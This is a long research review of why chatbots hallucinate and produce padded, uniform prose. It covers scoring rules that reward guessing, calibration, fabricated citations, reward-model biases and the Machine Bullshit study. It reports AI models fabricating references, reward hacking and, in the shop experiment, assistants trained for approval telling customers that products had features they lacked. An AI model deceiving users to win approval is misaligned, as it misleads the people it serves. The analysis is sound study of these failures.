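A model may well have memorised the facts that appear only once in its training text, so its errors need not concern them. Those facts matter because they indicate how many facts never appear at all, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about one in five. *Innovation* (2026) restates an earlier form of the result: a calibrated model's rate of false statements is roughly the probability of meeting a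 fact that was missing from its training text.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts repeat. They trained simple models that predict each item only from the one before, using 10,000 film facts listing actors, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate (the share of facts that appeared only once) went from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. It stayed below the singleton rate because the models were also miscalibrated, which the theorem allows for. Miao and Kearns then repeated as little as 5 per cent of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about those facts. False statements fell by up to 40 per cent with no loss of accuracy. They found similar effects in six of eight set-ups when they fine-tuned language models on invented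 biographies. Changing how often facts repeated therefore changed the models' behaviour as the theory predicted, although a film database is far tidier than the web.

The theory has trouble explaining invented references, for which chatbots are notorious. People mention books and articles repeatedly, on personal pages, in CVs and in other articles, so references should have a low singleton rate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of their paper, in *Nature*, and suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a catalogue. Invented references don't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, but the singleton rate can't explain the studies that the librarian's chatbot alluded to.

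### An exam with no penalty for guessing

The proof does not show that a finished chatbot has to make things up. A program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never do so. Kalai and colleagues therefore need a second explanation for why chatbots still make things up after dialogue tuning, and they attribute the problem to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might give it less than an answer containing factual errors.

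Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t), where t is the confidence below which the test should discourage guessing. Someone whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a person who is 50 per cent sure can expect 0.5 − 0.5 × 3, or −1, and should say "I don't know". (The 2025 version gives the penalty here as 2, which is a slip.)

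| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 50% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 | 0.5 |

The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong, and rarely declined to answer. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, it scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

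Kalai and colleagues also had four more capable models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each question twice and decline when the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in every model but also reduced accuracy, which fell from 71 to 61 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who cared mainly about the usual leaderboards would have a reason to leave the precaution out.

The incentive exists, but its effect on training is still inferred, because Kalai and colleagues did not compare a model trained for accuracy with one trained under a penalty for wrong answers. Their results also suggest that unstated rules are only part of the problem. When the instructions set the equivalent of a 3- or 9-point penalty, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. An incentive to guess in exams is also a different cause from text prediction,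 and a developer could remove one without the other.

### How far prediction favours the truth

A false sentence is as plausible as a true one only in some circumstances. A document that is accurate about one fact is probably accurate about others, so a model that distinguishes accurate documents from inaccurate ones will predict their next sentences better. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed in a tiny artificial model that this correlation is enough for a distinction between true and false to develop inside the network. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones, which lowered its prediction loss.

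Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what models learn from contradictory text. He trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59 per cent, though smaller models showed no preference. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the same model gave the correct solution about 49 per cent, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall to the length of the solutions.

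These models are tiny by current standards, and mathematical truths are unusually regular, but the pattern still makes sense. Random mistakes are hard to predict, so learning them does little to improve a model's predictions. A popular misconception is as regular as a fact, and in that case Routledge's compass points the wrong way.

### Base models are better calibrated

If text prediction made a model indifferent to evidence, the probabilities of a base model should be useless as a guide to whether it is right. They are in fact rather good. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent are correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error:

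ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. A score of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every band. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

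| Model | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, tuned (%) | Calibration error, base (points) | Calibration error, tuned (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 10.3 | 24.5 |

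Every tuned model was more accurate and worse calibrated. Without the chat format, the tuned models' average calibration error was still 13 points higher than the base models', and the format added fewer than three points more. OpenAI had reported the same change in GPT-4 in 2023. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) also found that the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording.

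A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, but a chatbot's answer is usually a sentence that could be phrased in many ways. To measure a model's confidence in such answers, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and the share of samples in the largest group is the model's confidence. By this measure, base models were well calibrated across four sets of questions when they answered in a word or a sentence. Tuned models were not reliably well calibrated, nor were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

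Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the prediction loss. If a model is 70 per cent confident on questions it gets right only 60 per cent of the time, it could lower its loss by being less confident, and long training should produce such an easy improvement. The explanation requires the model to have some estimate of its likely answer before it starts to write, which may be why the result doesn't hold when the model reasons step by step.

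Calibration is not the same as honesty. A model that gives each of 365 dates the same probability is perfectly calibrated and almost always wrong. Base models also do badly when asked to state their confidence. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage, the base models' average calibration error was about 39 points, and the tuned models did worse. So text prediction produces useful information about uncertainty but doesn't put it into the sentences people read.

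### Invented references

Fabricated citations allow a more direct comparison because readers can see them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked three base models and nine tuned versions of them 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine. On questions about real but little-cited works, an estimated 4.8 per cent of the base models' answers contained at least one fabricated or misused citation, compared with 56.7 per cent of answers after the last stage of tuning.

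Much of that gap arises because base models seldom cite anything. Only 5 per cent of answers from the base version of OLMo 2 contained a citation, compared with 76 per cent from the finished chatbot. The gap is therefore poor evidence that base models are more careful.

Naboulsi's other comparison avoids some of this difficulty by changing only the prompt. When he asked the tuned models for at least two citations, the share of answers with a bad citation rose from 34 to 74 per cent. Asking them for a long answer without mentioning sources had a much weaker effect. In the three base models, the request for citations lowered the rate from 9 per cent to under 1, though it rose in a fourth base model he added later.

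A model presumably learns what a reference looks like by predicting text, and tuning makes it supply one on request. Naboulsi had suspected that tuning rewards fake references because nobody checks them. He concludes that the results fit this suspicion but don't prove it, since a model that simply follows instructions might behave the same way.

### Likely sentences and dull ones

The argument about generic prose is that including a specific detail usually makes a text less probable, because many other details could have taken its place. Suppose a model assigns a 40 per cent probability to opening the librarian's answer with "Tool loss is an important consideration". It divides the other 60 per cent equally among a hundred openings that each contain a different figure, so each gets 0.6 per cent. The generic opening is by far the most likely single opening, even though the model will probably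 produce one with a figure.

What the librarian sees then depends on the sampling method. Greedy decoding will give her the generic opening every time, while plain sampling will give her a figure six times in ten. If the program applied a temperature of 0.5 to whole openings, the generic one would come up 98 per cent of the time. If the model has no information about her library, most of the figures it might give her are wrong, so a lower temperature would give her fewer invented numbers but more padding.

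Researchers have noticed that the most probable text is often bad. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) compared the probability of many generated responses with human ratings. Ratings rose with probability up to a point, but extremely probable text tended to repeat itself endlessly or turn into nonsense. The paper calls this the "likelihood trap".

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, proposed a reason. The information in a text is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a predictable text carries little. They suggested that people prefer text with about as much information as typical human writing, and dislike text with much more or much less. Ratings of human and machine text gave this what they call preliminary support. The proposal fits the complaint about padding, since the librarian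 could have guessed most of the answer she got. It may not fully apply to chatbots, because their developers have also tuned them to produce only text that a reward model scores highly, as *A Probability--Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) points out.

If prediction and sampling were enough to make prose generic, a base model's prose would be as uniform as a chatbot's under the same sampling settings. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made this comparison with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have released versions from every stage of training. Across 15 kinds of task, they sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The two finished chatbots' answers had only 38 and 34 per cent as much variety as the base model's.

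The loss of variety was clear in fiction. Sixteen stories from the base model were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while sixteen from either chatbot were about as varied as 2.6. The chatbots told similar stories, but their choice of words didn't narrow in the same way, and one chatbot's became much more varied, which fits the rich vocabulary that *SlopBench* found.

The base model's greater variety doesn't mean its answers were better. A language model acting as judge preferred the chatbots' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. On tasks with checkable answers, some of the base model's variety came from making different mistakes. The measures of variety compare answers with one another, so sixteen answers could be varied and all be empty. The comparison is strong evidence that prediction and sampling aren't enough to cause sameness, but only weak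 evidence that they don't cause padding.

### The same loss on different text

Prediction and tuning are hard to separate as causes, because the first stage of dialogue tuning is also text prediction, on example conversations. In Naboulsi's data, most of the rise in fabricated citations had happened by the end of that stage. A model that learns to predict an assistant who always has an answer may learn always to give one, even when it lacks the facts.

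Prediction therefore explains why a model with no record of the librarian's tools can still produce a definite figure, and why it does so most readily for rare facts that follow no pattern. Whether the model gives a figure, admits ignorance or writes three sentences about engaged communities depends on the text it learned to predict and on what developers rewarded afterwards, so prediction alone doesn't explain which of these it does.

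## Why training on human ratings favours padded and uniform prose

Suppose raters compare pairs of equally useful answers, one padded and one plain, and pick the padded one 55% of the time. Someone reading a few dozen of their choices wouldn't notice the preference, but a chatbot trained on those choices could end up padding nearly nine answers in ten.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

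Because the gap between two reward-model scores sets the odds of a choice, a 55 per cent preference makes padding worth log(55/45), or 0.20 points. The RLHF objective, which weighs these scores against drift from the starting model, has an ideal solution of a known form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The tuned model's probability for an answer y is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score r, and grows faster when the penalty weight β is small. A starting model that pads half its answers would pad 55 per cent of them after training with β at 1, in line with the raters' choices. It would pad 88 per cent with β at 0.1 and 98 per cent with β at 0.05.

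Training on ratings can increase padding even if raters don't like padding for its own sake. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out when training makes a model agree with the user more often, and the same algebra applies to other traits. Roughly, a trait becomes more common if the starting model's answers that have it score higher on average than those that don't. So if raters reward thoroughness and thorough answers tend to be long, training will also make answers longer. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, so figures like my 88 per cent illustrate the direction of the change and don't predict its size.

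*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) tested the process on formatting. It took a preference dataset with the format bias removed and added biased comparisons amounting to less than 1 per cent of the data. The resulting reward models strongly favoured those formats, and chatbots trained against them exploited this preference, especially when training kept collecting new answers. A small change in the ratings therefore changed how a chatbot wrote, but emptiness may be harder for a reward model to detect than a list.

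### Flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how reward models respond to five surface cues: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. To isolate each cue, they had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to strengthen that cue, and then rewrite the result to weaken it again. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. Comparing ordinary long and short answers wouldn't have isolated length, because long answers often contain more information.

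The pairs for vagueness were of similar length. In one example, about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer says that it "supports health, and enhances well-being". This answer has low density, in the terms of the editors' guide to slop.

Each cue had 100 questions. Those for length, structure and jargon came from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing. Three people judged each pair, and four open reward models scored the same pairs.

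| Cue | Reward models favoured the version with more of it | People favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Less often than people did | About 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Less than half the time |

On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4 per cent of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs testing jargon or vagueness. A model that picked the jargon version at random 47.5 per cent of the time would have disagreed with people on about 49 per cent of pairs, so these models were no better than chance at predicting when people would prefer jargon. Across all five cues, responses with more of the cue tended to get slightly lower approval from people (an average correlation of −0.12) and higher scores from a reward model (+0.36).

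When people saw a longer and a shorter version of the same answer, they chose the longer one only a third of the time, which complicates the idea that chatbots pad because people like padding. They had to write a reason for each choice, which may have made them read more carefully than a rater with hundreds of comparisons to finish. The vagueness result is less secure, because the questions needed expertise and three of the researchers did the judging.

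Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data to find where the bias came from. An answer with a list beat one without 65.5 per cent of the time, and an answer with jargon beat one without 54.4 per cent of the time. This imbalance helps to explain the bias towards lists and jargon, but on length and vagueness the data did not depart in a similar way from the judgments people made in the experiment. The choices in the data may not all have come from people, since another paper describes the collection as a hybrid of human and machine preferences.

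Developers also use chatbots as judges. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, none of them current, chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Their preferences on length and vagueness also differed widely from people's. Replacing human raters with a chatbot therefore wouldn't remove the problem and might make it worse.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues selected training comparisons in which neither answer had a given cue, then used GPT-4o to add the cue to the losing answer. Further training on 500 to 1,000 such examples per cue, with some ordinary comparisons added for structure and jargon, reduced the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, which could easily be chance, and rose slightly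 for structure and sycophancy. Because the added cue always appears in the losing answer, a reward model can learn to give lists lower scores even when they help.

Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed, so the correction did no obvious damage elsewhere. But Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with the corrected models. Their experiment shows what earns a high score, but not how much of the padding in a finished chatbot results from that scoring.

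### A taste for the familiar

A bias in favour of familiar text could make answers uniform even if nobody liked length or jargon. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They cite psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. As a measure of familiarity they use the probability that a base model gives to an answer, and they write the reward as

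r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how useful the answer really is, α is the weight that raters give to familiarity, and ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers compete. Putting this reward into the ideal solution above gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α / β

The exponent appears because exp(α · log π_ref / β) equals π_ref raised to the power α/β. If raters favour familiar text at all, α is positive and γ is above 1. When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for each, so their new probabilities are the old ones raised to the power γ and rescaled to sum to 1.

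Suppose three equally good answers start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their total, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If γ were 5, the first answer's probability would be about 0.92. The effect is like sampling whole answers at a lower temperature, except that training has built the change into the model.

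If the answers are equally useful, the generic opening about tool loss would become more likely in the librarian's case, and openings with a figure less likely. But a correct figure from her records would have a higher r_true, which could outweigh its unfamiliarity.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. Both answers in each pair had the same rating for correctness, but raters tended to find the more probable one more helpful. The estimate of α, which measures this tendency, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. One of those datasets contains GPT-4's judgments, so the bias isn't confined to people. The bias may partly reflect quality, because answers rated the same for correctness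 can still differ in clarity and completeness.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, putting 0.57 straight into the formula would make γ 6.7, but the converted weight would make it about 1.06, which would sharpen the probabilities only slightly.

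In one well-known example, a model was asked three separate times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". Each story continued with a woman called Elara vanishing and her side of the bed being cold. When the prompt asked for several stories with their probabilities, the results included an email from a friend and the death of the last star. Across creative tasks, this kind of prompt made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers at once, without probabilities, worked about as well. The tuned model can therefore still produce varied answers, but this fits many explanations of why its first answer is so predictable.

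### Fewer ways to continue

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing inside the model's probabilities. Their branching factor is the effective number of plausible next tokens:

B = exp(H(Y₁, …, Y_N | x) / N)

H is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of an output of N tokens given the prompt x. If the model always had 12 equally likely options for the next token, B would be 12. If it always had two, with probabilities of 95 and 5 per cent, B would be about 1.2.

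In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, tuned models generally had a branching factor (roughly, the number of plausible next tokens) two to five times lower than their base versions. At the start of an answer it could be ten times lower, falling from 12 to 1.2. Tuning affected the branching factor far more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of information in the prompt. This explains why changing the sampling settings often does little to a chatbot's answer, since there are few alternatives left to sample.

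The branching factor also tended to fall as an answer went on, in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of the text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the models continued. So the text already written narrows what is likely to follow, even without training on human ratings, and in tuned models this narrowing happens at a lower branching factor.

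A few words may be enough to narrow what a model writes next. In another experiment, a large base model wrote the answers, but a small tuned model supplied a word whenever the base model was very unsure. The small model intervened mostly near the start, and the branching factor fell afterwards. Yang and colleagues suggest that tuning mainly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", which lead to predictable text that the base model could already write. Some of the fall may simply reflect the experiment's design, since the small model chose the word at the points where the base model had the most options.

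A low branching factor isn't a fault in itself. Someone reciting a phone number has only one correct way to continue, and a precise answer can be as predictable as an empty one. The branching factor measures only the loss of options, so readers would still have to judge whether the remaining ones have any substance.

### Where "delve" came from

Overused words seem easier to study because researchers can count them. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused, including "delve" and "intricate", and that had spread through biomedical abstracts since 2020 for no obvious scientific reason. The words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so ordinary training text was an unlikely source of the overuse. A small corpus of national varieties of English gave no support to the popular theory that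 the words came from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared Llama 3.2 before and after tuning by having both versions continue the first halves of 9,853 abstracts. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the tuned model 51.4 times. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. This links the overuse of these words to tuning, but the tuned model had learned from example conversations as well as preferences, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

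Juzek and Ward therefore recruited 400 people to act as raters. Most were in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the suspect words and one with few. Of the 4,039 ratings left after quality checks, 52.4 per cent favoured the abstract with more of the suspect words.

Training could amplify a slight preference like this, but the evidence for it is weak. The main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant gave as many as 20. Juzek and Ward present a second analysis, which allowed for differences between participants and between abstracts, as confirmation. But its significance test compares 52.4 per cent with zero rather than with 50 per cent. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about three points either way, so an even split remains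 possible. Participants also tended to reject abstracts containing "nuanced", the word whose use had risen most, perhaps because they had learned to associate it with AI.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the explanation to "not X but Y" constructions. It argues that if preference training can make a model overuse a word, it can make it overuse a sentence pattern too. The argument is plausible, but it relies on the word studies and adds no experiment on raters.

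OpenAI investigated why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, using access to its own training that outside researchers lack. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that use of the word had risen by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. A reward signal for that personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures, and a feedback loop in training spread these metaphors to other modes.

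OpenAI says in *Where the goblins came from* that it removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor even without the Nerdy personality. The case is good evidence that a small, misplaced reward can create a verbal habit that persists outside its original setting. It is weaker evidence about human taste, because the fault lay in a reward signal and nobody has shown that raters wanted goblins.

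### Ratings or examples

In most of the models that researchers have measured stage by stage, prose lost more of its variety while the model was learning from example conversations than during the preference training that followed. This suggests that human ratings are not the main cause of uniform prose.

| Model and task | Variety lost in learning from examples (%) | Variety lost in preference training (%) |
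|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B, poems | 54 | 22 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | 62 | 4 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | 38 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 7B, stories | 42 | 21 |
| OLMo 2 13B, stories | 15 | 26 |
| RLHFlow, an open training project, stories | 42 | 4 |

The Tülu figures come from Zhang and colleagues and the Olmo 3 figures from Karouzos and colleagues. Both sets measure differences in meaning as a share of the base model's variety. The last three rows, from Yang and colleagues, show falls in branching factor, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable between studies. Only the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 lost more in preference training.

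The content of the examples seems to matter more than the method of learning from them. If the examples all follow one house style, a model that learns them well will follow it too. Olmo 3 Think learned from about 2.3 million answers written by just two other models. Olmo 3 Instruct started from Think at that stage, and typically regained about 40 per cent of the lost variety after learning from a broader set of examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that learning from examples can make a model more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

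This doesn't rule out human ratings as a cause, because raters' tastes may have reached the new model indirectly, through examples written by tuned chatbots such as GPT-4. Karouzos and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning. These versions kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety, which shows that reinforcement learning needn't reduce variety much. But the rewards didn't cover creative writing, and a judge didn't prefer their stories to the base model's.

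The chat format may also make prose more uniform. Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, found that the markers separating user and assistant messages made answers more alike, even at high temperatures. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that tuned models that had to choose evenly among several options gave the same one more than 94 per cent of the time. In some cases that option was over a million times as likely as the alternative, so no available temperature setting could have made them equally likely. The paper attributes this to training on instructions.

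A prompt that supplies few facts could also produce padding, even without any bias in training. The librarian gave the chatbot no loan records, so it had little specific to say. Yang and colleagues found that extra information in a prompt didn't always narrow a model's options and sometimes widened them, but they didn't measure whether the answers became more informative. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same question for both answers in each pair, so a shortage of facts in the prompt can't explain why reward models scored the vague version higher.

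They suggest that vague statements do well because raters can't easily show them to be false. A rater with the library's records would mark down a wrong figure but could hardly fault a remark about engaged communities.

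## Whether training for approval loosens the link between belief and claim

A rater who doesn't have the library's records can't penalize a wrong figure either. A chatbot trained on this kind of approval may learn to give the answer the rater wants even when it has been given the correct one. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues tested this on chatbots trained to satisfy customers. They compared the chatbots' claims with the facts the chatbots had been given and with a measure of the models' own beliefs.

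### A shop assistant with a stock list

In the main experiment, a customer asks an online shop's assistant about three products of the same kind, such as televisions. The customer sees only the prices and insists on one feature, say 8K resolution. The assistant has a list of eight features for each product. Liang and colleagues varied whether the cheapest product's list showed that it had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or gave no information about it. This produced 3,600 scenarios, and in two-thirds of them an honest answer would disappoint a customer hoping for a bargain.

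The assistants were two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which could already hold a conversation. Their extra training came from an earlier paper by much the same team, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played a customer who talked to the assistants of two shops and chose the more satisfying service before finding out what the product was like. The training used 10,000 of these choices and no human ratings. The team checked ten scenarios with 30 people each, and in every scenario the majority chose the same shop as the simulated customer.

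The table shows how often each assistant told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the stock list said | Llama 3, before (%) | Llama 3, after (%) | Llama 2, before (%) | Llama 2, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Nothing either way | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

Claims in the middle row are unfounded, and claims in the bottom row are false. In one conversation, the customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button. The list showed that two models had the button but gave no such information for the third, which was the cheapest. Before training, Llama 3 reported this. After training, it said that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest.

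With one training method, simulated customers gave Llama 2 an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. But their purchases scored −0.71 on average, where a purchase that lacked the required feature scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0, so they would have done better to buy nothing. The same training did not have this effect when customers gave feedback after the outcome was known, which suggests that the timing of the feedback caused the effect, rather than the extra training.

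### The Bullshit Index

False claims alone don't show indifference to truth, because the model might have misread the list. Liang and colleagues therefore also used their multiple-choice measure of belief: p is the probability a model gave to yes when they asked it separately whether the product had the feature. Another language model then read what the assistant had told the customer and recorded the claim, y, as 1 for yes or 0 for no. The Bullshit Index is one minus the size of the correlation between belief and claim:

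BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) · √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief behind the yes claims, μ₀ is the average belief behind the no claims, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of claims that are yes. An index near 0 means claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means claims are almost unrelated to beliefs. The formula ignores the sign of r, so consistent lying also gives an index near 0.

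Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Claims, in the same order | Correlation r | Index | What the model is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 | Reporting its beliefs |
| no, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 | Reversing them |
| yes, no, yes, no | 0.16 | 0.84 | Largely ignoring them |
| yes, yes, yes, no | 0.66 | 0.34 | Saying yes more readily |

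In the last row, belief averages 0.67 for the yes claims and is 0.2 for the single no. With σ at 0.30 and q at 0.75, r is 0.66. The claims still follow the order of belief perfectly, because the only no was for the statement with the lowest belief. The model's threshold for saying yes has dropped, and this counts as partial indifference on the index.

The flaw matters because training for approval is likely to lower the threshold for saying yes. If a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and it says yes to anything above 0.5, its index is 0.13. If it says yes to anything above 0.1, its index rises by 0.35 to 0.48, although its beliefs determine its claims as strictly as before. Liang and colleagues found a rise of 0.285 after RLHF, with a margin of error of about 0.07, so a lower threshold could in principle account for all of it.

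The stock-list results suggest that a lower threshold for saying yes doesn't fully explain the change. A lower threshold alone should multiply the odds of a yes by roughly the same factor in all three cases. For Llama 3, the odds rose about 6-fold when the product had the feature, 16-fold when it lacked the feature and 21-fold when the list didn't mention the feature. For Llama 2, they rose about 5-fold, 11-fold and 13-fold. The assistants therefore became more likely to say yes in general, and their answers also depended less on the facts. The facts still had some influence, as Llama 3 made the claim 98 per cent of the time when it was true and 68 per cent when it was false.

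A low threshold can do as much damage as indifference. An assistant who says yes to anything with a 30 per cent chance of being true will mislead a lot of customers, but he isn't a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense, because he would say no if he were surer that the answer was no. A measure based on order would distinguish a low threshold from indifference. For example, one could compare every claim answered yes with every claim answered no, and count how often belief was stronger in the yes claim. In the table, this is true of every pair in the first and last rows, but only three pairs in four in the third. Neither measure works for a model that answers yes to everything, since there are no denials to compare.

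The measure of belief is also shaky. It comes from the first token of the model's reply to a two-option question, although in a third of the scenarios the right answer is that the list doesn't include the information. Tuning also tends to distort the probabilities that models give in multiple-choice tests, which could change the correlation even if the model treated its customers the same way. Liang and colleagues accept that token probabilities may miss some of a model's uncertainty. They still conclude that their models had become uncommitted to reporting the facts, more than confused about them.

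*RLHS* complicates that conclusion a little. After the shop training, Llama 3's accuracy on a test of judging whether someone else's answer contains a hallucination fell from 57 to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The model may have lost some ability to tell true from false, or its habit of saying yes may have spread to questions outside the shop setting.

### Four kinds of misleading prose

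The index does not measure wording, so Liang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, label the replies for four faults. Empty rhetoric is fluent and persuasive but has no substance. Paltering uses true statements to mislead, usually by leaving something out. Weasel words are vague qualifiers and appeals to unnamed authorities, used to avoid a firm commitment. Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

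The table shows how much more common each fault became after RLHF in the shop and on two broader tests, apparently in percentage points. The last column gives each fault's estimated effect on the value of the customer's purchase with the other three faults held constant, first before RLHF and then after.

| Fault | Example | Shop | BullshitEval | Political questions | Effect on purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
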